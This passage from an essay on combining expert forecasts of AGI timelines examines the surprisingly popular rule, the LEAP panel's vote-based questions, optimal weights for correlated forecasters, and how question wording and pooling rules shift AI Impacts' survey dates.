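Karger and colleagues' remedy for private information is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This works for an obscure article but not for an unreleased model, because staff at AI laboratories usually can't share what they have seen. If each person on the other team had a 0.1 percent chance of knowing about the model, they would all miss it 95 percent of the time, and the prize would reward laboratory staff for ignoring their best evidence.

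### Answers that are more common than people predicted

The surprisingly popular rule also uses this kind of prediction, to identify cases where a minority knows more than the majority. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The analyst then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people chose a different one.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the "surprisingly popular" method by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent would if it were. People who know these figures, but not which case is true, will predict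 a share between 60 and 90 percent. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60 percent, so "yes" is less common than people predicted and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

The rule could apply to AGI in the same way. Suppose 100 experts say whether, given current evidence, AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2040, and 35 say yes. The 35 know that their view is unusual and predict on average that 30 percent will say yes. The other 65 rarely meet anyone who expects AGI so soon and predict 10 percent. The average prediction is (35 × 30 + 65 × 10)/100, or 17 percent. The actual share, 35 percent, is about twice that, so the answer under the rule is "yes".

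Now suppose the 65 have been reading company leaders' forecasts in the press and predict that 45 percent of the experts will say yes. The average prediction rises to about 40 percent, which is more than 35, so the rule chooses "no" even though nobody has changed their mind about AGI. The rule is reliable only if people know roughly how many experts would say yes if AGI were near and how many would if it weren't. People can guess how many Americans would get a state capital wrong, but nobody has seen how experts vote shortly before AGI.

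Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48 percent fewer on state capitals and 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. The art questions look most like AGI forecasting. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 percent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once for each person. AGI forecasters may similarly share a belief that big changes take a long time, so a majority vote could give that belief too much influence.

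But in all these tests, the truth was already settled, and some people knew it or had good evidence for it. Prelec and colleagues say that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. For AGI, the rule can't distinguish a minority with better evidence from one that merely shares an unusual belief.

People could also manipulate the rule by deliberately underestimating support for the answer they favor. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this. This scoring method rewards accurate predictions of others' answers and answers that are more common than predicted. In the first AGI example, the experts who said yes would get about ln(35/17), or 0.72, for their answer, and the others would get ln(65/83), or −0.24. An analyst could turn such scores into weights today, but the weights would have the same weakness as the rule.

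### Asking a panel whether AGI exists

LEAP's AGI question also depends on other people's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen. The median date of 2050 is therefore a forecast of when most panelists will agree that AGI exists.

People will probably disagree about whether a given system meets LEAP's definition of AGI, but a panel vote gives an answer that people can score forecasts against. The panel's decision also depends much less on one person's views than the 2022 tournament's approach, which left a similar decision to Bostrom alone.

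When an event is obvious, a vote on whether it happened reflects the event itself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), by the critic Yarrow Bouchard, gives the example of a volcanic eruption, which practically all volcanologists would agree had happened. AGI is unlikely to be so obvious. Bouchard thought LEAP's description of slow progress by 2030 amounted to AGI or something close to it, while a LEAP researcher replied that some people believed AI had already reached that level.

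The vote could therefore come after AGI, if panelists want years of evidence from workplaces, or before it, if an impressive system persuades them too soon. If the typical forecaster expects a three-year delay, a forecast of a 2050 vote implies AGI in 2047. That delay would explain little of the gap of more than twenty years between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. The same delay matters more for a forecaster who expects AGI in 2027, because their answer to LEAP's question should be 2030.

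Forecasters must also guess who will vote. LEAP's organizers plan monthly surveys only through 2028, so after that someone would have to extend the panel or assemble a new one. The vote would probably come sooner with new members from AI companies than with skeptical academics.

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* leaves even more open to interpretation. It asked whether there would be "scientific consensus" by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Forty-five percent of respondents thought this likely and 49 percent unlikely. Two respondents could expect the same AI in 2040 and still answer differently because one thinks a consensus requires more agreement, a problem that LEAP's majority rule at least avoids.

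### The correction to LEAP's first results

The survey behind LEAP's first release, published in November 2025, asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answers were 23 percent for the "rapid" scenario and 28 percent for the "slow" one. Murphy and colleagues mistakenly presented these forecasts of a vote as the average expert's probabilities of the scenarios.

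Bouchard compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote as a 55 percent chance of winning. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, uses worked examples to show that the probability an expert gives a scenario can be far from the share of panelists the expert expects to choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. The expected share of votes is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Because LEAP's scoring penalizes squared error, 36 percent is the expert's best answer.

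If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23 percent, the published average, that expert would think rapid progress only about 4 percent likely, because 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is about 23. An expert who gave the same answer but trusted every panelist to judge correctly would think it 23 percent likely. The published figure therefore can't show how likely the experts considered rapid progress, and it is weak evidence of how much they disagreed with the leaders of AI companies.

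Some respondents probably answered a different question from the one LEAP asked. The scenario descriptions made the question three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it, and nobody knows how many others did.

LEAP's researchers defended asking about votes because they wanted a question they could score, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that some people would call progress rapid whatever happened, and that it is still useful to know what they expect their colleagues to say. titotal replied that a single question cannot separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. A respondent who answers 50 percent may think rapid progress has an even chance of happening, or may think the panelists will choose at random.

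titotal's solution is to ask both questions, and it would suit AGI well. A forecaster would give a probability that AGI will exist by 2040 and a probability that a majority of the panel will say so by then. The organizers could score the second answer, and the difference between the two would show how much the vote affects the date. LEAP's AGI question avoids the worst of the earlier problem, because it asks for a probability and not a share of votes. But the institute's heading for the results still says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which leaves out the vote.

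### Whether knowing what others think deserves weight

Shortly before the 2022 tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments about long-range scenarios and about which explanations are insightful. These scores would supplement accuracy scores on questions that resolve. In the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Weighting participants by how well they predicted others' forecasts would therefore tend to lower the combined estimate of AI risk.

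Judging participants' forecasts by how well they predict their colleagues' estimates would be a mistake if the worried participants were right about AI and wrong only about their colleagues. People often assume that others think as they do, which by itself makes people with unusual views worse at predicting the group. Suppose the group's median estimate of a risk is 3 percent, and everyone guesses halfway between that median and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 1 percent guesses 2 percent and misses by 1 point. Someone whose own estimate is 20 percent guesses 11.5 percent and misses by 8.5 points. The first person gets a much better score without knowing any more about the risk.

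The main objection to these methods is that they can penalize a minority for being right. The 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold. A reciprocal score based on that figure would have given a squared error of zero to someone who also said 2.3 percent, and 0.23 to someone who said 50 percent. Once AI won gold, the squared error was 0.95 for the 2.3 percent forecast and 0.25 for the 50 percent forecast.

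Karger and colleagues reply that the reference group should consist of forecasters with strong records who work independently of the people they are scoring. A forecaster then has little reason to expect the group to be biased, and so no reason to imitate a bias. They also suggest using more than two teams, so that friends have a harder time coordinating their answers and no single team sets the standard.

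This reply is good for questions like those in the 2021 experiment, where the superforecasters' record was relevant and their answers were the best available. It is weaker for AGI. The superforecasters of 2022 also had excellent records, but they underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. To choose a good reference group for AGI, an organizer would need to know whose judgment about AGI to trust, which is what the organizer was using the scores to find out.

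A variation on the method avoids choosing one reference group. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and others on forecasting China, which identifies four schools of thought and suggests that the best forecasters will be those who can predict what each school would say. For AGI, an analyst could ask forecasters to predict separately the median date given by people who expect AI to speed up its own development and by people who, like Erdil, expect computing shortages to slow it down. Holding a minority view would not lower forecasters' scores if they understood the other side. A high score would show that a forecaster knows the arguments on both sides, but it would not show which side is right.

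## When a less accurate but more independent group should count

The classical model scores each expert separately, so an expert who repeats what the rest of the panel knows gets as much weight as an equally accurate one who knows something different. The best weight for an expert depends on how much their knowledge overlaps with the panel's, as well as on their accuracy. An economist whose AGI dates are usually further off than a machine-learning researcher's can still improve the combined forecast if the two tend to be wrong for different reasons.

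### The best weight for two forecasts

John Bates and Clive Granger published a formula for this in 1969, which Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, use to study cases where forecasts overlap heavily. The combined forecast is w₁ times the first forecast plus (1 − w₁) times the second. The weight that makes its average squared error as small as possible is

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

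Here s₁ and s₂ are the typical sizes of the two forecasters' errors, meaning the square root of the average squared error, and r is the correlation between those errors. If r is 0, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict the other's. If r is 1, both always miss in the same direction and in a fixed proportion. The formula assumes that neither forecaster is too early or too late on average.

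Suppose machine-learning researchers typically miss the dates of AI events by 10 years and adjacent experts typically miss them by 15 years. The table gives the best weight for the adjacent experts and the typical error of the combined forecast.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for adjacent experts | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 years | 9.0 years |
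| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 10.0 years | 11.2 years |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 0 | 10.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.8 years | 11.9 years |

If the two groups' errors are independent, the adjacent experts deserve almost a third of the weight, even though their errors are 50 percent larger than the researchers'. At a correlation of 0.6, they deserve 7 percent, and including them reduces the typical error by less than two weeks. Equal weighting is riskier because it beats listening to the researchers alone only if the correlation is below 0.25.

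In practice, the choice is often between adding more experts of the same kind and adding different ones. Adding a second group of researchers who are as accurate as the first, and whose errors correlate 0.9 with theirs, would reduce the typical error from 10 years to 9.7. Adding the adjacent experts instead, at a correlation of 0.2, would reduce it to 9.0. The adjacent experts, though less accurate, are the better addition as long as the correlation between their errors and the researchers' is below about 0.46.

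The adjacent experts' forecast should get zero weight when the correlation between the two groups' errors equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 10/15, or two thirds. This happens, for example, if adjacent experts take the researchers' date and add their own unrelated mistakes until their errors are 1.5 times as large. Their forecast is then just the researchers' forecast plus noise.

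### Negative weights

When the correlation is above two thirds, the formula gives the adjacent experts a negative weight, which moves the combined forecast away from theirs. If the researchers' date is 2040 and the adjacent experts' is 2060, a correlation of 0.8 gives a combined date of about 2035, earlier than either. This happens because two groups with such similar errors have probably missed in the same direction, and the less accurate group has probably missed by more. If so, the researchers' date is also too late, and the gap between the two dates can be used to estimate by how much.

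Analysts rarely trust this, because the answer changes so much with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the combined date is 2027. At 1, it is 2000, and the formula gives a typical error of zero, which means complete certainty about a date 26 years in the past. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), a paper on combining physical measurements, warns that when a weight is negative, a poorly known correlation can make the result look more certain than it is.

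The usual remedy is to replace negative weights with zero. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), barring negative weights works like assuming that the forecasts move together less than the data suggest. But zero is an arbitrary limit. When Radchenko and colleagues chose the limit from the data for a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, the combined forecasts beat equal weights by more than 10 percent for inflation and more than 20 percent for unemployment. They had years of quarterly outcomes, which nobody has for AGI, so a group that the formula would weight negatively should probably get zero weight.

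### How many forecasters a panel is worth

The same logic applies within a group. If n people are equally accurate, with typical error s, and every pair's errors correlate by r, the squared error of their average is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of k independent people would have a squared error of s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters, by the same formula as for related test questions:

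k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten people carry the information of about 2.7 independent ones, while LEAP's 339 experts would carry that of about 3.3, as would a thousand people. The number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits and found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

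Ignoring the correlation between forecasters makes a combined forecast far too confident. Suppose ten forecasters start from even odds, and the evidence each has seen moves them to 70 percent. Their combined evidence would justify 99.98 percent if it were independent, but only about 91 percent if the ten are worth 2.7 independent forecasters. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) used data from 85 people judging 180 questions and found that methods that treated the people as independent were overconfident, while a model that allowed for correlation did better.

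A group of less accurate forecasters can therefore produce a more accurate average. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* concludes that the most accurate type of forecaster should form the majority of a small panel, while the type whose members' errors are least correlated should form the majority of a large one. Suppose the researchers typically miss by 10 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, because they read the same papers and use the same models, while the adjacent experts typically miss by 15 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The average forecast of five researchers then typically misses by 8.2 years, and that of five adjacent experts by 9.0. With ten in each group, the two are about equally accurate. With a hundred, the researchers' average misses by 7.8 years and the adjacent experts' by 6.8.

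Those correlations are invented, and adjacent experts who all get their view of AI from the same few newspapers could easily have more strongly correlated errors than researchers do. The two-forecast formula uses the error of each group's average or median, and evidence about individual economists or biologists isn't enough to determine that error.

### Agreement between fields in LEAP

LEAP is the best place to look for independence between fields, but it found hardly any difference between them. Murphy and colleagues caution that each of their 408 comparisons between fields uses only part of the panel and so can miss real differences.

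With about 60 people in each group, a real gap of a fifth of a standard deviation between two fields would be statistically significant about 19 percent of the time. If gaps of that size were typical, LEAP should have found nearly 80 significant results. It found 32, which fits a typical gap of around a tenth of a standard deviation. So on the questions LEAP asked, an economist's forecast was on average almost the same as a computer scientist's, and it hardly matters how an analyst divides the weight between them.

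Agreement between fields should add more confidence if they reached the same numbers separately than if they did so by reading the same things.

The resolved questions suggest that the fields share errors. If two groups' errors are independent and typically of size s, their forecasts should differ by about 1.4 s, so when forecasts nearly coincide, either all the groups are close to the truth or they are wrong together. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75 percent at the end of 2030, but it was 94 percent by September 2026. That error is large compared with the small differences between fields, which means that the fields were wrong together.

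Some of the common ground came from the survey. LEAP shows every participant the same background and past figures, which saves time and probably improves the forecasts but also passes any mistake on to everyone. For the share of US work hours that people do with generative AI, participants saw a starting value of 2 percent. A later version of the underlying paper put the range at 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The experts' median forecast of 18 percent for 2030 is nine times the figure they saw but a little over four times the newer midpoint. Anyone who reasoned in multiples of the starting value would have made the same mistake, whatever their field.

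The written explanations also show that experts relied on some of the same sources. Among those who thought AI was likely to solve a Millennium problem, the reason cited most often was a single public statement by Hassabis. Thirty experts citing that statement provide only one piece of evidence, along with thirty opinions about how far to trust it.

In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases call for combining the evidence behind people's probabilities, because the probabilities alone don't reveal what each person has seen. An analyst could try this with the 1.7 million words of explanation that LEAP's participants have written, grouping forecasters by the evidence they cite. One group might rely on METR's task lengths and another on the spread of earlier technologies. These groups would probably differ more than computer scientists and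 economists do, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

Superforecasters differed from the experts somewhat more than the fields differed from one another. They expected significantly less progress than the experts on 26 percent of the forecasts and significantly more on 4 percent, although this comparison uses the whole expert panel and so detects smaller gaps. This difference also seems to be shrinking. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. Both groups may be better forecasters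 now, but their convergence makes each less useful as a check on the other.

### Who answers the survey

Recruitment may also have made the fields look more alike than they are. The organizers identified 4,013 people from citation lists, conferences, companies and policy institutes. The table shows how many completed at least one survey.

| Field | People identified | Completed a survey | Share |
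|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The median expert in LEAP spends 44 minutes on each monthly survey. An economist willing to do that is presumably more interested in AI than most economists, and may follow the same newsletters and benchmark results as the computer scientists in the panel. LEAP's economists could then agree with its computer scientists even if the two professions as a whole do not. Participants could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. The organizers required these people to meet standards of expertise, but people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, who often think as they do.

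Respondents are known to differ from invitees in two ways. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has paid a lot of attention to risks from AI, made up 14 percent of invitees and 28 percent of respondents. This group was defined broadly and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of invitees and 8 percent of respondents.

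Murphy and colleagues corrected their sample by giving Effective Altruists less weight and laboratory employees more, and the overall results barely changed. This is only weak reassurance. The correction reduced the Effective Altruism share from 28 to 12 percent, so even if that group's forecasts were 10 points higher than everyone else's, the average would fall by only 1.6 points. And doubling the weight of the few laboratory employees who answered cannot show what the others would have said, especially if those with the most to reveal were less free to take part.

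### An error that everyone shares

Averaging the forecasts of independent groups cancels the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. In the earlier example, the researchers and adjacent experts had independent errors of 10 and 15 years. Suppose both groups also have a shared error, typically of 20 years. It could come from a breakthrough that nobody foresaw or a common habit of expecting slow progress.

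With the shared surprise included, the researchers miss by 22.4 years, the adjacent experts miss by 25, and their errors have a correlation of 0.72. The best weight for the adjacent experts is still 0.31, because the shared error drops out of the formula. But the best combination now misses by 21.7 years, only about 3 percent less than the researchers alone, compared with 17 percent less without the surprise. Even a hundred more otherwise independent groups would not bring the error below 20 years.

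The repeated underestimates of AI progress look like this kind of error, and cautious groups weren't the only ones to make them. *AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive scenarios, and events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Yet Todd points out that it put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Including the boldest forecasters would not have corrected the average revenue forecast.

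An analyst can instead try to correct the combined forecast for its past errors. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, test the simplest version, which adds half of the last error to the next forecast. They first apply it to an example from Bates and Granger, monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The better of two forecasts had a mean squared error of 188, and averaging the two reduced it to 150. The correction reduced it further to 103, a larger gain than averaging had produced. It also helped with US economic forecasts, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead or when the last available error was old.

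There is no earlier AGI date from which to measure forecasters' error, so the analyst has to use their error on other questions. The corrected date depends almost entirely on which questions the analyst chooses. On FrontierMath, experts forecast a result for a little over five years ahead, and models passed it in about one year, a fifth of the time. If the same ratio held for AGI, the 24 years from 2026 to LEAP's median of 2050 would shrink to about five, giving 2031. But most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and total output by now, and correcting by that record would leave the median at 2050.

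Like the correction for company leaders' dates, this one assumes that the bias will last. It also assumes that the bias carries over from resolved questions to AGI, and that forecasters have not already corrected for it. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's participants raised their estimates of AI's impact, so an analyst who moves their newest dates earlier to offset their 2025 errors may be correcting the same mistake twice.

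### Estimating the correlation

To estimate the correlation between two groups, an analyst needs resolved questions that both groups forecast. For each question, the analyst subtracts each group's median forecast from the outcome and puts the errors on a common scale, for instance by dividing them by the spread of individual forecasts on that question. The square roots of the two groups' average squared errors are s₁ and s₂. The average product of the groups' errors, divided by s₁·s₂, is r.

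*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), which concerns forecasts of how much work software projects will take, notes that errors measured from zero combine shared bias, a tendency to miss on one side, with chance errors that happen to move together. Subtracting each group's average error first leaves only the chance errors. Measuring from zero is appropriate if the bias will continue but misleading otherwise. It could, for example, give company leaders a large weight just because they were slightly too optimistic, which offset everyone else's excessive pessimism.

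Bates and Granger's airline data show how uncertain an estimate of the correlation can be. The two forecasts' errors had a correlation of about 0.55, but with only 12 months of data, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.85. In the example of researchers and adjacent experts, that range puts the adjacent experts' best weight anywhere from 0.31 to −0.39. They deserve positive weight only if the correlation is below two-thirds, and showing that a correlation of 0.55 is below that threshold would take more than 110 independent questions.

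The resolved questions about AI fall far short of that. The four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament provide little more evidence than one independent question would. LEAP has enough questions to do better, but most of those that have resolved also come from a single period of fast progress.

Economic forecasters have decades of data but still struggle to use the correlations between forecasters' errors to set weights. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examined pairs of professional forecasters who had predicted US economic growth for at least 40 of the same quarters. Every pair's errors were positively correlated, mostly strongly, even after an adjustment for unforeseeable surprises. In tests on new data with 6,648 groups of three forecasters, a plain average beat the estimated best weights about half the time. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research,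 reports that methods that ignore correlations have done better than those that try to use them, because the correlation estimates are so poor.

Elliott and Liao also give a rule for when estimating weights is worthwhile. Even in the best case, estimating weights for m groups from T past questions raises the squared error by a fraction of roughly (m − 1)/T. For two groups and the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, treated as independent, the increase is 2.6 percent. This cancels the gain in the example with the shared 20-year surprise, where the best weights beat equal weights by 2.6 percent. With seven groups, the increase would be about 16 percent.

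*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes a compromise, which is to estimate a single correlation and use it for every pair of experts. Seven groups of AGI forecasters form 21 pairs, so one better estimate would replace 21 poor ones. This method outperformed the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with little data. It can guard against overconfidence in a large panel, but it treats every group as equally independent, so it can't identify a group that deserves extra weight for seeing things differently. An analyst has to judge that from what the forecasters read, whom they work with and what evidence they cite.

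## How wording and pooling change the combined date

After settling on weights, an analyst still has to choose which question the forecasters answer and how to combine their answers into one date. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much each choice matters. The organizers tried several wordings on randomly chosen groups and released the raw answers, which a later analyst combined in other ways.

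### From three answers to one date

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778, or 15 percent, took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views on AI risk. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected human-level AI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

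In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group of 1,714 people when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. One version of the question asked for the number of years until HLMI was 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years.

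Three points do not give a probability for every year, so the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero at the time of the survey, rises, and then levels off slowly toward 100 percent. Two numbers control its shape, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not all three. For someone who gave the median answers, a gamma curve that reaches 10 percent after 5 years and 50 percent after 20 years reaches 90 percent after about 53 years, close to their answer of 50 years.

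The researchers then averaged the heights of the curves in each year. The average reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, which became the headline date.

That date is now mainly a record of what researchers thought in 2023. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, but authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the larger pool doesn't explain the jump. AI Impacts summed up its 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers with the words "sooner than we thought". This suggests that the dates moved earlier again, although those researchers gave a slightly later date than before for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

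### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts asked another 774 people, also chosen at random, about the full automation of labor, which it defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average curve reached 50 percent in 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

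Chance differences between the two groups can't explain a gap this large. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the two questions differ in meaning, because they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment was not part of either question.

The questions did differ in other ways. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The chance of full automation reached only 20 percent around 2051, when the chance of HLMI had passed 50 percent. For the missing assumption to explain that gap by itself, respondents would have to think a disruption that prevented automation was about 60 percent likely by then, enough to reduce 50 percent to 20, and few researchers can have believed that.

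The preceding questions are a better candidate explanation. People in the occupations group first forecast when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

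A third estimate from the same survey was close to the HLMI date. Researchers said what share of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date, because each person judged only one area, and the slowest area determines when machines can do everything.

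The choice between the two dates matters outside the survey because most readers see only one of them. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, called that year's headline date biased because it left out the answers about occupations. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both.

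### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent used the same form throughout the survey.

For HLMI, the average curve for respondents who gave years reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040. For respondents who gave probabilities, it took 34 years, until 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two and would have been different if AI Impacts had used only one form of the question.

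The raw answers show the same effect before any curve fitting. Half of the people who gave years said that HLMI would be 50 percent likely within 20 years. The median person who gave probabilities put the chance at 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40 years. For retail salespeople, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was a 50 percent chance by 2043, but about 85 percent of the people who gave years put the 50 percent point at 2043 or earlier.

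One likely reason is that asking for a year presumes that the event will happen, while asking for a probability lets people answer zero. At least half of the people asked for the chance of full automation within ten years answered zero. The periods in the question may also influence answers, since asking about 40 years from now suggests that the event could be that far away.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing effects within one definition are 10 to 15 years, and the gap for HLMI is slightly larger. Anyone comparing two surveys should therefore check which form of the question each one used before concluding that one group of experts is more cautious.

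### Which choices in the analysis matter

Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 answers to see how much the date depended on the analysis. Some of the original gamma curves fitted badly, and more than 15 percent fitted extremely poorly. One respondent had given an event a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. The survey researchers had chosen the curves that minimized the squared gap between probabilities. This measure gives the gap between 90 and 95 percent the same weight as the gap between 50 and 55, although going from 90 to 95 percent halves the remaining doubt.

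Adamczewski tried a measure that penalizes such errors more heavily, other families of curves, and curves that pass through all three of a person's points. None of these changes affected the combined result much. The last kind of curve comes from Adamczewski's own proprietary software, so the finding that the choice of curve hardly matters runs against any commercial interest in the software.

The rule for combining the curves had a larger effect, though mostly on the early and late years. The four rules in common use treat disagreement differently.

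**Averaging probabilities** means averaging the forecasters' probabilities for a given year, as AI Impacts did. Suppose one forecaster gives 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles of 2027, 2030 and 2035 for AGI, and another gives 2045, 2060 and 2085. The combined 90 percent range runs from about 2027 to 2082, which reflects both forecasters' views and is wide because they disagree. The combined median falls between 2035 and 2045, when neither forecaster thinks AGI is likely to arrive.

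**Averaging quantiles** means averaging the years at each probability. In the same example, it gives 2036, 2045 and 2060. The range is only 24 years wide, the average of the two forecasters' ranges, because this method does not count their disagreement as uncertainty. It gives about a 5 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2036, though one forecaster was 95 percent sure it would arrive by 2035.

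Averaging also gives misleading results when a few people give enormous numbers. Asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50 percent likely, respondents gave an average answer of 1,310 and a median of 20. For full automation of labor, the average was 784,000 years.

**The median** is the middle forecast when the forecasts are put in order. It gives the same answer whether the analyst uses probabilities or years. With an odd number of forecasters, the middle probability for 2040 is at least 50 percent if and only if more than half of them put their own 50 percent date in 2040 or earlier.

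The median ignores how extreme the outliers are. Suppose five people give AGI a 1, 2, 5, 50 and 90 percent chance by 2035. The average is about 30 percent and the median is 5. For 2100, the same people give 10, 80, 95, 98 and 99 percent, so the average is 76 percent and the median is 95. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, so it rises more steeply and looks more confident. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for full automation and for each of the four occupations.

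The median can also be unstable when opinion splits into two camps. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of researchers gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100 percent. If 51 people out of 100 answer near 100 percent and 49 answer near zero, the median is near 100 percent. If two of the 51 switch, the median falls to near zero, while the average drops by only about two points.

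**Averaging log-odds** gives extreme forecasts more influence than a plain average does. The analyst converts each probability to odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasts of 1 and 10 percent combine to 3.2 percent. If the first forecast is 0.1 percent instead, the combined forecast drops to 1.0 percent, while the plain average only falls from 5.5 to about 5.1 percent. The rule makes sense if the forecaster has evidence for odds of a thousand to one. It is a poor choice if people write tiny numbers to mean "unlikely", and a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero.

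So many researchers answered 0 or 100 percent that averaging log-odds was unusable on the survey without first replacing the extreme answers with milder ones. It gave roughly the same curve as averaging probabilities only after Adamczewski replaced everything below 10 percent with 10 and everything above 90 with 90. That replacement is hard to justify, because half of the respondents had to say when an event would become 10 and 90 percent likely.

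For this survey, the pooling rule made little difference to the year in which the chance reached 50 percent, but a large difference to the later years. Under AI Impacts' method, which averages the probabilities, the curve for full automation does not reach 80 percent until 2843. The minority who think full automation is nearly impossible hold the average down, since it cannot pass 80 percent while a fifth of the panel stays at zero.

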